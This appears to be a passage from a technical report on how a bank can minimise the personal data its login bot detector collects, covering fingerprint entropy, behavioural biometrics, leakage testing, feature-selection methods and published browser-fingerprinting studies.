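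These results put the canvas hash and font list among the bank's most revealing device signals. In the 2018 French sample, the canvas had 8.5 bits of entropy, the User-Agent string 7.2 and the font list 6.9. Browser makers have since removed detail from the User-Agent string. The TLS handshake fingerprint and the property counts mostly reflect the browser and its version, so they should add little to what the User-Agent string already reveals. The webdriver flag has almost no entropy, only 0.08 bits if one visit in 100 sets it. The IP address is harder to rank because the number of people who share one varies widely.

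### Recognising people by typing and movement

Studies of typing and movement usually report an equal error rate. The systems they test accept a sample as a person's own if it is similar enough to that person's profile. The equal error rate is the error rate at the similarity threshold where a system rejects the right person as often as it accepts a wrong one. A lower rate means that people can be identified more accurately from the data.

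*Comparing Anomaly-Detection Algorithms for Keystroke Dynamics* (Killourhy and Maxion, 2009) reports the experiment closest to a login page. Fifty-one people each typed the same ten-character password 400 times over eight sessions. The best of 14 methods had an equal error rate of 9.6%. It was trained on 200 repetitions from each person, which a customer who logs in once a week would take almost four years to produce.

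Longer texts identify people better. *TypeNet* (Acien et al., 2021) used recordings of 168,000 people typing on physical keyboards and 60,000 typing on touchscreens. Its neural network compared short samples of free text, with equal error rates of 2.2% for keyboards and 9.2% for touchscreens. Errors increased only moderately as the number of people grew to 100,000. However, each keyboard volunteer typed all the sentences in one sitting, so the network may have partly recognised the keyboard or the person's mood that day.

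Mouse and touch studies are much smaller. In *User Authentication Through Mouse Dynamics* (2013), Shen and colleagues asked 37 people to perform a fixed series of mouse movements lasting about 12 seconds. Their system accepted 8.7% of impostors and rejected 7.7% of genuine users. In *Touchalytics* (2013), Frank and colleagues recorded 41 people scrolling on phones. The median equal error rate was 0% within a session, 2% to 3% between sessions, and just under 4% a week later, so some of the patterns a touch model uses are evidently specific to the session. In *HMOG* (2016), Sitová and colleagues combined motion-sensor readings with taps and typing from 100 people, and achieved equal error rates of 7.2% when participants were walking and 10.1% when they were sitting.

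These figures describe a comparison with one claimed identity. Finding an unknown person in a large set of stored profiles is much harder. At an error rate of 2.2%, a typing sample would wrongly match about 22,000 of a million customers. But the bank rarely has to search all million. If it knows that the login comes from a particular family's home connection, it only has to use the typing to distinguish between two or three people. A weak behavioural feature can therefore identify someone once the bank combines it with an IP address.

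### What movement reveals about age, mood and illness

Typing and movement can also reveal traits the bank never intended to measure. Giot and Rosenberger (2012) predicted the sex of 133 people from how they typed fixed text, with about 91% accuracy. In *Child or Adult?* (2015), Vatavu, Anthony and Brown distinguished children aged three to six from adults in 86.5% of cases using a single touch, and in up to 99% using seven or more touches. Young children are easy to distinguish from adults, though, so this result does not show that a bank could tell a 45-year-old customer from a 55-year-old.

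The evidence on emotion is weaker. *Identifying Emotional States Using Keystroke Dynamics* (Epp, Lippold and Mandryk, 2011) describes a study in which volunteers reported their feelings during normal computer use. Models recognised states such as nervousness, sadness and tiredness from their typing with accuracies of 77% to 88%. The study was small, and a model that learns how someone types when tired often learns that person's habits too, so it may fail on other people.

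Parkinson's disease has received the most careful study, because it makes finger movements slower and less regular. *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (Giancardo et al., 2016) compared 42 people with early Parkinson's to 43 people without the disease. Participants copied a text for about 15 minutes. A model using only how long they held each key down distinguished the two groups with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.81. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A clinical finger-tapping test had an AUC of 0.75 on the same people.

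The same research group then tested typing at home and found an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.83 in the clinic (Arroyo-Gallego et al., 2018). At home, the model detected 73% of people with Parkinson's and correctly cleared 69% of those without it. If the bank applied it to 10,000 customers, of whom 100 had Parkinson's, it would flag 73 of those 100 and about 3,070 people without the disease. This would be useless as a diagnosis, but flagged customers would still be more than twice as likely as the average customer to have Parkinson's.

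### From the laboratory to the login page

A login gives the bank much less data than most of these experiments used. A customer may type a username and a ten-character password in five seconds, and a password manager fills in both without any typing. Typing also changes with the keyboard or an injury, so recognition is likely to be less reliable than the published error rates suggest. The small Parkinson's studies don't show whether the disease can be detected from such short samples.

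A customer types the same password at every login, so the bank can compare identical sequences of keys, and it can collect these logins for years. One login may reveal almost nothing about a tremor, but 300 stored logins from the same customer might reveal a good deal, including the month in which the typing began to change. The risk depends heavily on what the bank stores. The published studies suggest that detailed keystroke timings are the most revealing of the three behavioural signals, though motion-sensor readings may come close. The mouse path on a login page is often short, but its risk also grows as the bank stores more recordings.

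### A leakage test for the bank's own features

Because published rates transfer so poorly, the bank has to measure leakage on its own login page. It can train two models on exactly the features the detector would receive, one to re-identify customers and the other to predict a sensitive trait. The test processes personal data, so the bank should run it on volunteers, with explicit consent from those who disclose a tremor.

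For re-identification, the bank needs at least two logins from each volunteer on different days. It trains the model on the earlier logins and tests whether the model can match each later login to the right person. Splitting a single session in two would make the task too easy, as the touch study shows. With 500 volunteers, random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

To test whether a signal reveals a trait such as a tremor, the bank trains the model on some volunteers and tests it on others. If the same person appears in both groups, the model can recognise that person and repeat the stored answer without having learned anything about tremors. Volunteers with and without the trait should also be of similar age and use similar devices, because otherwise the model may be detecting differences in age or device instead.

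The bank should report both results with a confidence interval calculated over people, not logins, because ten logins by one customer are not ten independent pieces of evidence. It can check the procedure by shuffling the labels at random and repeating the test. If the score stays above chance, information has leaked from the training data into the test.

With invented results for 500 volunteers, and 60 people with a tremor compared with 60 without, the report on the mouse path might look like this:

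| Feature | Correctly re-identified (chance: 0.2%) | AUC for tremor (chance: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Straightness of the path, as one number | 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 1.7%) | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.66) |
| Full path, with times and positions | 28% (24% to 32%) | 0.78 (0.70 to 0.86) |

The full path clearly reveals both identity and illness, so the bank would need a very good reason to keep it. The straightness score alone gives results compatible with chance. The bank should repeat the test with the other features included, because the score may reveal more when combined with the IP address or typing speed.

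A result near chance does not prove that a feature is harmless. With only 120 volunteers, the interval for the straightness score extends to 0.66, which would be a real leak. The model may have been too weak, and someone with a better one, or with a year of logins per customer, might succeed. Even if the score doesn't reveal most mild tremors, it may make a severe one obvious, and an average over all volunteers can obscure this. The test also covers only the trait that the bank chose, so a null result for tremor doesn't show whether the feature reveals dyslexia or age.

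A result near chance can support only a limited statement in the impact assessment, such as "with this model and one login per person, we found no re-identification above 1.7% among 500 volunteers". The bank should repeat the test whenever it adds a feature, keeps data longer or combines the score with a new source.

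## Selecting the smallest sufficient set of features

Data minimisation limits the bank to the personal data necessary for its purpose, but the GDPR gives no formula for finding that amount. The bank has to find it by experiment, by deciding how well the detector must perform, measuring what each feature adds, and stopping when the set performs that well. It also needs the results of its leakage tests, because two feature sets that catch the same bots can reveal very different amounts about customers.

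### The procedure

1. Fix the purpose and the error rates. The purpose here is to detect automated logins. The bank might allow the detector to miss at most 50 of every 1,000 bot attempts while asking at most 1% of real customers for a code.
2. Remove features that fail a legal test however well they perform, such as a keystroke comparison without explicit consent.
3. Start with the least revealing set that could plausibly work.
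4. Test the remaining features from the least to the most revealing. Add one only if it improves detection on held-out data, meaning logins the model has not seen in training, by a margin stated in advance.
5. Stop when the set meets the required error rates, then check whether any feature in it has become unnecessary.
6. Run the leakage test on the whole set, together with the other data the bank will store beside it.
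7. Record the rejected features, the reasons, and the date of the next review.

The bank has to choose the required error rates before it sees any results. Otherwise it could require whatever the largest feature set achieves, and every feature would look necessary.

The held-out logins should be later than the training logins and include attack tools absent from the training data. A thousand bot attempts may all come from three programs, so the bank should calculate the uncertainty of each gain over attack campaigns, not over single attempts. It should also check the error rates for smaller groups, such as people who use screen readers. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) points out that the GDPR also requires data to be "adequate", which can mean collecting more about groups that a dataset underrepresents.

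The experiment itself intrudes on privacy, since the bank can't compare features without collecting them. A 2025 survey of data minimisation in machine learning by Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, notes that conventional feature selection assumes access to all the raw data. The bank should therefore run a short trial on a limited sample, with consent where reading the device requires it, and then delete the signals it rejects.

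### A detection floor or a privacy budget

Let S be a set of features and L(S) a measure of what it reveals, such as its entropy in bits or the success rate in the leakage test. Let D(S) be the share of bot attempts that a detector using S catches at the permitted rate of false positives. The bank can then set a detection floor d:

minimise L(S) subject to D(S) ≥ d

or a privacy budget B:

maximise D(S) subject to L(S) ≤ B

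The detection floor fits data minimisation better than a budget does, because data that the detector does not need to reach d are not necessary. With only a budget, the bank could keep adding features for tiny gains until it reached the budget. A budget is still useful as a second limit. If no set of features satisfies both the floor and the budget, the bank has to change something else, for example by sending codes to more customers.

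The choice of L matters as much as the choice of formula. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) start by removing as many entries as possible from a dataset without raising the model's error by more than a set amount. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) similarly counts the inputs that remain active in a trained model. Both measures give equal weight to a webdriver flag and a canvas hash. Staab and colleagues call the number of features a naive measure of risk, partly because it ignores correlations. Switching off an input inside a model also does not improve privacy if the bank's script still reads the signal.

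A single limit on leakage may be too crude when a set of features reveals several things about a person. *MaSS* (2024) places a separate cap on the information that transformed data may leak about each sensitive attribute. The bank could set one limit for re-identification and another for what the features reveal about tremor. *FeatureSense* (2025), on audio sensors, instead combines usefulness and leakage into one score with an adjustable weight. With such a score, a large enough gain in detection can outweigh any amount of leakage.

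In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested such trade-offs on surveillance video. They trained one model to detect abnormal events and another to infer private attributes, such as gender and skin tone, from footage altered in the same way. They discarded any alteration setting that another setting matched or beat on every measure. The remaining settings form the Pareto frontier, along which detection can improve only if privacy worsens.

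| Treatment of the video | Detection (AUC; chance: 50%) | Inference of private attributes (F1 score; lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 0.396 |
| Every fifth frame | 77.1% | 0.329 |
| People blurred | 75.6% | 0.211 |
| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 73.9% | 0.201 |
| Background removed | 50.6% | 0.259 |

Removing the background ruined detection and still protected privacy less than blurring the people in the video. The amount of data removed is therefore a poor guide to the value of removing it. The detection videos had no labels for private attributes, so the two columns come from different video collections and the exact trade-off between detection and privacy is uncertain.

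### Ways to search, and what a greedy search can miss

With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Ten features give 1,024, which the bank could test one by one, but 253 features give about 10⁷⁶. Three kinds of method avoid testing every set.

A filter method scores features before anyone trains a detector. A common score is mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), which measures how much feature X reduces uncertainty about whether a visit is automated (Y). *LLpowershap* (2024) lists speed and the ability to handle many features among the advantages of filters.

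A wrapper method trains the detector on different sets of features and compares the results. This is slower than scoring each feature separately, but it can account for how features work together. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that improves the results most, while backward elimination starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least.

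A penalised method selects features during training. The lasso, for instance, minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where wⱼ is the weight the model gives to feature j. A larger λ drives more weights to exactly zero, and those features drop out. The bank can adapt the penalty to λ Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|, where cⱼ is higher for a more revealing feature. However, a fixed cⱼ ignores overlap: the canvas hash reveals less to a bank that already has the full User-Agent string.

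Forward selection and backward elimination are both greedy: they take the best single step each time. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020), a tutorial, notes that neither is guaranteed to find the best set. Suppose half of customers use Windows and half macOS, and bots claim each system equally often. The bots' TLS handshakes are also split evenly between Windows and macOS types, but every bot's handshake contradicts its User-Agent string. The two signals together expose every bot, but forward selection would reject both because neither distinguishes bots from customers on its own.

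*Testing for Feature Relevance* (2017) describes how a feature may add significant value only when certain others are present. Conversely, *Outsourced Privacy-Preserving Feature Selection Based on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) gives a small example in which a filter would choose two features based on their scores, although the two together cannot determine the right answer. The simplest remedy for a fraud team is to turn a suspected interaction into one feature, such as "handshake matches User-Agent string", and test that.

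### FPSelect

The closest existing tool for choosing fingerprint attributes is FPSelect (Andriamilanto, Allard and Le Guelvouit, 2020), which was designed for authentication. A website stores each user's browser fingerprint and checks it at login alongside the password. The modelled attacker knows how common each fingerprint is and submits the most common ones. The "sensitivity" of an attribute set is the share of users this attacker can impersonate.

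FPSelect looks for the attribute set C with the lowest usability cost c(C) that keeps the sensitivity s(C) at or below a limit α:

minimise c(C) subject to s(C) ≤ α

The cost combines the fingerprint's size, the time needed to collect it, and the number of attributes that change between visits. In the paper's example, six users all have cookies enabled, so an attacker who guesses "enabled" can impersonate all of them. Language and screen size together give each user a different fingerprint, so the attacker's guess can match only one of the six. Time zone adds nothing because language already determines it.

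Andriamilanto and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the best set. Their algorithm searches along k paths at once:

1. It starts from empty sets and extends each one by every available attribute.
2. It saves any set that meets the limit α as a possible solution and does not extend it further, since a larger set would only cost more.
3. From the sets that miss the limit but cost less than the cheapest solution so far, it keeps the k most efficient. Efficiency is the cost saved compared with using every attribute, divided by the sensitivity.
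4. It repeats these steps until it has nothing left to extend, and returns the cheapest solution.

FPSelect was tested on 30,000 browsers and 253 attributes from the French data behind *Guess Who?*. The tests combined four limits on the share of users an attacker could impersonate, from 0.1% to 2.5%, with 1, 4 or 16 guesses per account. FPSelect found a set of attributes that met the limit in nine of the twelve cases. In the other three, even all 253 attributes were not enough. For example, an attacker with four guesses could still impersonate 63 of the 30,000 users, or 0.21%.

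Collecting every attribute took almost ten seconds on average, while half of the sets that FPSelect found by following one path took less than 0.6 milliseconds. Adding the attributes with the highest entropy until the set met the limit led to a usability burden 1.8 to 14 times that of FPSelect's solution. Choosing by conditional entropy, which allows for overlap between attributes, still led to 1.3 to 15 times the burden. Following three paths instead of one helped little and sometimes produced a more burdensome set, because the search remained greedy.

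### What changes when the goal is detecting bots

In authentication, a feature that distinguishes customers from one another is valuable because it makes their fingerprints harder to guess. FPSelect chose the height of the visible browser window in every solved case, partly because its entropy was 8.5 bits. A bot detector needs features that separate customers from bots and, ideally, are the same for all customers, because telling customers apart only reduces their privacy.

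The bank therefore has to replace the share of impersonated users in the formula with the share of bots missed at a fixed false-positive rate, and the usability cost with a measure of leakage. Andriamilanto and colleagues allow a privacy cost, provided it rises with every added attribute. Joint entropy can stay the same if another feature already determines the added one, so the bank should add a small fixed amount to the entropy for each feature.

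A harder problem is that FPSelect relies on sensitivity never rising as the set grows. *BrFAST* (2021), which presents a tool built on FPSelect, states the same condition. The condition holds for fingerprints because an extra attribute cannot make them easier to guess, but it can fail for a trained model, since an extra feature can worsen its performance on new data. FPSelect stops immediately if the full set's sensitivity exceeds the limit, so a bank that copied this rule might overlook a smaller set that works.

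FPSelect also models an attacker who guesses from a fixed distribution, whereas bot operators change their programs once a website starts blocking them. The bank should therefore test each feature against bots that its own staff have programmed to fake it.

### A worked example with five features

All figures in this example are invented. The bank starts with 1,000 known bot attempts that got past its limit on logins per IP address. It requires the detector to miss no more than 50 of them, adds a feature only if it catches at least 10 more, and allows a total of 3 bits of entropy. In each test, it sets the threshold so that 1% of real customers have to enter a code.

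| Feature | Entropy added, given the features already chosen | Bots missed, before and after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-Agent string matches TLS handshake (yes or no) | 0.14 bits | 140 after | Starting set |
| Webdriver flag | 0.07 bits | 140 → 110 | Add |
| Property counts match the stated browser (yes or no) | 0.16 bits | 110 → 48 | Add, then stop |
| Straightness of the mouse path, in four bands | 1.9 bits | 48 → 42 | Reject |
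| Canvas hash | 7.1 bits | 48 → 35 | Reject |

The bank starts by checking whether the User-Agent string matches the TLS handshake, because the server receives both without a script. It then adds the webdriver flag, which catches another 30 bots and reveals almost nothing about the visitor. Adding the property match reduces the number of missed bots to 48, and the bank stops adding features. It tests the last two only to complete its record.

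The mouse path does not improve detection by the required margin. The canvas hash does, but the detector already meets the minimum performance without it, and adding it would exceed the limit on identifying information. The three chosen features have a joint entropy of 0.37 bits, which narrows the group of possible customers by a factor of about 1.3. Adding the canvas hash would raise that factor to almost 180.

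The bank then tries removing each chosen feature. The detector misses 60 bots without the webdriver flag, 75 without the handshake match, and 110 without the property match, so it needs all three. The flag now adds only 12 detected bots, down from 30, because the property match catches many of the same ones. Five features give only 32 possible sets, so the bank can test them all to confirm that the greedy search didn't miss a smaller sufficient set.

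If the bank had used only the 3-bit budget, it would have added the mouse path to catch six more bots. If it had required no more than 40 misses, no feature set within the budget would have met that requirement, and the bank would have had to send more codes or openly reconsider its limits in the impact assessment.

The final leakage test still matters because 0.37 bits is an average. A customer with a rare privacy browser might be the only one to fail both matches. The bank should therefore delete the individual results soon after login.

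Of the ten candidate signals, the bank keeps the webdriver flag, the IP address for counting attempts, the User-Agent string and TLS handshake fingerprint for one comparison, and the property counts for another. It drops the canvas hash and the mouse path after testing. It does not test the font list, keystroke comparison or motion-sensor readings because it has already ruled them out for this purpose on legal grounds.

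### Coarser values, fewer records and staged collection

The bank can also reduce the data behind the features it keeps. *Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams* (2025) distinguishes between removing records, which keeps private information out of the training set, and removing features, which mainly reduces the data a model receives when it makes a prediction.

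Coarsening is a milder alternative to removing a feature. The bank might record the straightness of a mouse path in four bands instead of to three decimal places. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) measured how well a classifier worked on coarsened personal data and how well an attacker could reconstruct the original values. Most methods showed a clear bend in the trade-off between accuracy and privacy, which is a natural place to stop coarsening. But several differently coarsened versions of the same data together leaked more than any one of them. If one file puts a customer's key hold time between 80 and 100 milliseconds and another puts it between 90 and 110, anyone with both files knows that it lies between 90 and 100. The bank should therefore use the same bands in every file.

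Shanmugam and colleagues propose ending the collection of training records once the slope dσ/dn falls below a chosen threshold, where σ(n) is the model's performance after n records. They argue that collecting data beyond the point of diminishing returns is hard to justify as "necessary". In their experiments on recommendation systems, many common ways of fitting the performance curve overestimated the benefit of more data, so a bank that relies on a simple forecast will tend to collect too much. A fraud model's curve can also become steep again when bots change, so the bank has to repeat the measurement.

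Staged collection reduces what the bank reads from each visitor. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, give the example of a lender that approves a loan if

job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income ≥ 0

where every value lies between −1 and 1. An applicant with a job value of 1 will be approved whatever the other two values are. For an applicant with a job value of −0.9 and a location value of 1, no income can change the refusal. The lender needs no further data from either of them. The algorithm asks for the feature likely to settle the prediction fastest and stops when the outcome is sufficiently certain. In some tests people had to disclose only about 10% of their information for the same accuracy.

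A bank could similarly analyse mouse movements only when the simpler checks leave a score close to the threshold. Most customers would avoid the mouse check, but those with unusual browsers would face it more often. The method also assumes that the data used in the simpler checks are genuine. A bot that fakes these data well would never reach the mouse check, so the bank should sometimes run its own test bots through every stage.

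### Why a smaller dataset can still leak

Ganesh and colleagues found that much of the data in their experiments was unnecessary. On records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign, their best method kept 18.75% of the training data and lost only 2% in accuracy.

Privacy did not improve at the same rate. With most methods, an attacker could still match almost every original image in a dataset of handwritten digits to its reduced version after about 80% of the data had been removed. The test favours the attacker, who already holds the complete originals, but it shows how few values are enough to single out a record. Ordinary feature selection did not effectively reduce re-identification in either dataset, because the features it kept could identify people on their own. A bank that dropped nine crude features but kept the canvas hash would get the same result.

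An attacker can also reconstruct deleted values from those that remain. For example, a TLS handshake fingerprint can suggest much of a deleted User-Agent string. Ganesh and colleagues found that the risks of re-identification and reconstruction did not always decrease together, so a bank that tests for only one cannot assume it has dealt with the other.

Penalising features with many distinct values cut the re-identification risk on the digits by more than half for the same loss of accuracy, although doubling the weight on privacy gave a worse trade-off. Even a rough privacy score was therefore better than minimising size alone.

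There may be no single smallest set. In five runs of one algorithm on the telemarketing data, no two of the reduced datasets shared more than about a quarter of their entries. A bank that finds several sets of similar size and accuracy should choose the least revealing one and record the alternatives.

### When attackers adapt

Martínez Llamas and colleagues raise a serious objection to any such procedure. They argue that an organisation can always justify collecting more data, because attackers are ahead of defenders and no organisation can guarantee full protection. They add that strict data minimisation conflicts with the legal duty to ensure security.

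The objection is correct about held-out tests, which measure performance against known bots. A small feature set has a real drawback, because a feature that adds nothing today may catch next month's attack, and a detector with three features is easier to study and evade than one with thirty.

Security law requires appropriate rather than perfect protection, so a bank can treat its detector as good enough once it reaches a stated error rate. Without such a limit, no amount of data would be excessive. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, explains that data minimisation rules out stockpiling personal data in case they prove useful later. A possible future attack is therefore a reason to prepare a feature, but not to collect the data for it from every customer now.

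Collecting more data may also add little lasting security. Martínez Llamas and colleagues describe a launch setting that hides automation in Chromium browsers, and software that generates realistic mouse and keyboard events. Once bots imitate a signal, it becomes less useful for detection, but collecting it still intrudes on customers' privacy as much as before. The bank should therefore remove features that no longer meet the margin as readily as it adds new ones.

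Better models might need less data. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that more capable language models could perform as well with less personal information in the prompt. Prompting is a very different task from scoring logins, though, and Staab and colleagues warn that more powerful models can also leak more of their training data.

A practical compromise is to keep features in reserve. The bank can build the mouse check, test it on volunteers and its own bots, complete the impact assessment, and leave the check switched off. It might switch the check on if the detector misses more than 80 bots per 1,000 for two weeks, and off again after 30 days unless a new test shows that the check is still necessary. The bank would start with little data on how its customers move the mouse, so the check would work less well at first. In the meantime,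 the bank can lower the score at which it asks for a code, which requires no new signal.

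## Detecting false browser identities with coarse fingerprints

Two of the three features the bank kept in the worked example, the handshake match and the property match, test whether a browser is the one named in its User-Agent string. The bank can do this without recognising the customer, so coarse features are enough. An ideal feature for detecting Firefox 140, for example, has one value for everyone who uses that browser and a different value for everyone else.

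Detailed fingerprints are poorly suited to detecting false browser identities. In *Him of Many Faces*, Wu, Sun and colleagues compared fingerprints from 36 billion requests to 14 commercial websites. A commercial detector had classed 42.5% of the requests as malicious. Every browser feature except the plugin list had higher entropy among ordinary users than among attackers, who often reused their scripts. Detailed fingerprints are therefore better at distinguishing ordinary users from one another than at distinguishing attackers.

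### From 513 candidate features to 28

*Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of a coarse fingerprint check. The researchers worked with a large, unnamed financial company to find account takeovers in which a fraudster uses stolen login details and a browser disguised as the victim's. The company required the check to take less than 100 milliseconds and collect no more than about a kilobyte per user.

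Their features come from JavaScript prototypes, which are the browser's built-in lists of what a script can do with each type of object. The prototype for "Element", for example, covers the parts of a web page. Browser makers add properties to these prototypes and remove them between versions, so the number of properties is a clue to the version. The script records only this number, not the names of the properties.

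The researchers started with 1,006 prototypes and kept the 200 whose counts varied most between browser versions. They added 313 features from an earlier study, each recording whether a particular property exists. The company then ran a script with all 513 features on part of a shopping platform for eight months.

Customers' browsers were less uniform than test machines. Some counts differed between copies of the same browser because a user had changed a Firefox setting or installed an extension. The DuckDuckGo extension, for instance, adds two properties to Element. In one day's data, 186 of the 513 features had the same value in every session. The researchers removed the least reliable and least informative features, which left 22 counts and six yes-or-no features.

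The model became slightly less accurate with more features. It classified 99.60% of sessions correctly with 28 features, 99.52% with 32 and 99.41% with 42. The researchers did not test fewer than 28 features, so these results do not show that 28 is the minimum. The bank would have to test smaller sets itself.

### Clusters and the risk score

The model was trained on about 205,000 logged-in sessions between March and mid-July 2023, covering 113 browser releases. Kalantari and colleagues first grouped the sessions by their 28 feature values, without using the User-Agent strings. Principal component analysis, which combines overlapping features into fewer variables, reduced the 28 features to seven variables that kept 98.5% of the variation. This simplifies the calculation but does not reduce data collection, because the script still has to read all 28 features.

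They then applied k-means clustering, which assigns each session to the group with the nearest centre. They chose 11 groups because adding more barely improved the fit, and then identified the most common User-Agent strings in each group. One group contained Chrome and Edge 110 to 113, for example, and another contained Firefox 101 to 114. The 99.6% figure is the share of sessions that fell into the usual group for their User-Agent string. It measures how well the groups separate browser versions, not how much fraud the model finds.

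When a new visitor arrives, the model finds the group that matches the counts. If it is not the usual group for the User-Agent string, the model calculates the distance between the stated browser s and each browser u in the matching group:

d(s,u) = 20 if the makers differ, otherwise ⌊|version of s − version of u| / 4⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the risk score is the smallest of these distances. Suppose the User-Agent string is for Chrome 112. If the counts fit the group with Chrome 102 to 109, the score is ⌊3/4⌋ = 0. If they fit the group with Chrome 69 to 89, it is ⌊23/4⌋ = 5, and if they fit Firefox 101 to 114, it is 20. The scale makes sense because an incomplete update or an extension can cause a small mismatch, while a Chrome browser with Firefox's properties is much harder to explain innocently.

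### How much fraud the mismatches revealed

The model flagged 897 sessions. The company supplied three tags for comparison: whether the IP address was unfamiliar, whether the cookie was new, and whether the company linked the session to an account takeover within 72 hours.

| Sessions | Unfamiliar IP address | New cookie | Linked to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 49% | 0.43% |
| Flagged | 78% | 75% | 2% |
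| Flagged, score above 1 | 93% | 89% | 3.89% |
| Flagged, score above 4 | 94% | 85% | 5.83% |
| 897 chosen at random | 48% | 53% | 0.22% |

Takeovers were almost five times as common among flagged sessions (2% of 897) as among all sessions (0.43% of 205,000), and more common still at higher scores, so the mismatch is a warning sign. But the model flagged about 18 of some 880 takeover-linked sessions and missed the other 98%. For each one it caught, it also flagged about 49 sessions with no known link to a takeover.

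These results would be very poor for a detector used alone, but the check may still be useful as one feature among several. It flagged only 0.44% of sessions, so a bank could ask for a code in each one and stay within its limit of 1% of real customers, though it could not justify blocking those sessions.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The company decided which sessions were linked to takeovers, so any fraud it overlooked counts as honest use. The flagged sessions also come from the model's training data. With only about 18 cases, the 95% interval for the takeover rate is roughly 1.3% to 3.1%, though even the lower end is well above 0.43%. The data cover only logged-in users, partly to keep out bots, so they provide little evidence about credential stuffing.

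In a separate test, Kalantari and colleagues created 53 profiles in four browsers that fraudsters use to disguise themselves. The model flagged 41 (77%). The researchers had chosen products whose property counts they knew could contradict the User-Agent string, so the rate for all such products would be lower. The gap between this 77% and the 2% at the company suggests that most of the takeovers did not involve such a browser.

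### Whether coarse fingerprints can track people

Only 0.3% of the fingerprints in the company's data were unique, and 95.6% belonged to anonymity sets of more than 50. In Gómez-Boix and co-workers' 2018 study of a French website, these figures were 33.6% and 8%. The French sample was ten times larger, which should have lowered its share of unique fingerprints, so sample size cannot explain the difference.

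However, the company counted sessions, not people, so a customer with a rare browser who logged in 60 times could make up an anonymity set of 60 alone. The researchers could not correct for this because the session numbers were random. The true share of customers who stand out may therefore be higher than 0.3%.

Kalantari and colleagues' claim that coarse fingerprints "by design, cannot be used for user tracking" is too strong. About 600 of the 205,000 sessions (0.3%) had a unique fingerprint. Combined with a household's IP address, a few property counts may also be enough to tell a parent who uses Firefox from a child who uses Chrome. The web tracking review *SoK* points out that the techniques that expose an impostor can also re-identify someone who has deleted their cookies or opened a private window. Coarse fingerprints are of limited use for tracking because so many people share the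 same values and because those values change as browsers update.

The User-Agent string was the most revealing feature, with 5.97 bits of entropy, compared with 2.51 bits for the most revealing count. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that the counts add nothing to what the string reveals. That depends on the conditional entropy of the counts once the string is known.

The paper's own data suggest that these counts reveal little identifying information about most people. Among sessions on one day with the same Chrome version on Windows 10, 96% had identical counts. Learning the counts of someone in that majority adds only about 0.06 bits of identifying information. For anyone in the other 4%, it adds at least 4.6 bits, which narrows the group by a factor of 25 or more. Some of these people will simply have an unusual setting or extension, so the check reveals most about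 the customers who are most likely to fail it by mistake.

Property counts are much less useful for tracking than a canvas hash or font list. The bank can delete the counts after use and shorten the User-Agent string to the browser's name and main version number, which are all the comparison needs. The terminal equipment rule still applies, because a script reads the counts.

### When the model needs retraining

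A table of browser versions soon goes out of date, so Kalantari and colleagues check the model a few days after new versions of Chrome, Firefox and Edge appear. They retrain it if a new version falls into a different group from the closest earlier one, or if fewer than 98% of its sessions fall into the same group.

The model trained on data up to mid-July 2023 passed this check for about three and a half months. Versions 115 to 118 of all three browsers stayed in the expected groups, with more than 99% of each version's sessions placed in the same group. On 31 October, that share fell to 97.2% for Chrome 119, and Firefox 119 moved to the group containing Chrome and Edge 90 to 101 because Mozilla had substantially changed the Element prototype.

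Without retraining, almost every honest customer who installed the new Firefox would have received a score of 20, the same as someone whose browser had a false identity. The bank should therefore switch the check off for any version that is not yet in its table. The figure of three and a half months comes from only one observation, and the next large change could come with any release.

The bank can update most of the table without customer data by installing each new browser version on test machines. In one experiment with 430 fingerprints from test browsers on Windows, the 28 features grouped every browser correctly. Test machines don't have customers' extensions and settings, though, so the bank should also check a small sample of real logins for innocent mismatches.

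This procedure detects changes in browsers but not changes in fraud, so a model can group every new browser correctly while catching fewer attacks each month. Wu and colleagues describe a commercial detector that addresses this with two models. A fast one classifies each request from data such as the IP address and TLS fingerprint, and a slower one also uses the history of each user, device and network. Experts review disagreements between the models and errors reported by websites, and their corrections go into the next round of training. Such a system can recover faster from new attacks, but it requires records about individual users, which a simple version table does not. For its narrow check, the bank can instead regularly measure the detection rate on confirmed attacks and its own test bots.

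### Looking for impossible combinations

Browser Polygraph compares every attribute it collects with the User-Agent string, whereas Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, look for contradictions between any two attributes. They bought traffic from 20 services that sell fake website visits and gave each service its own web address, so they knew that every visit to those addresses was automated. This makes their labels more reliable than a company's record of suspected fraud. Between September and November 2023 they collected 507,080 requests, each with more than 30 browser attributes, a cookie and an IP address.

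Some contradictions occur within a single request. Visitors whose browsers identified the device as an iPhone reported 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones have only 12. An algorithm searches for values, such as "iPhone", that appear with suspiciously many values of another attribute, and a researcher then decides which combinations are impossible. Others appear over time, as when a browser with the same cookie later reports a different number of processor cores.

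The researchers added the resulting rules to two commercial detectors. The share of bot requests caught rose from 55% to 77% for one and from 47% to 71% for the other. With only the rules that check single requests, the detectors caught 76% and 70%. A bank could therefore leave out the rules that compare requests over time, which most resemble tracking, and lose less than one percentage point of detection.

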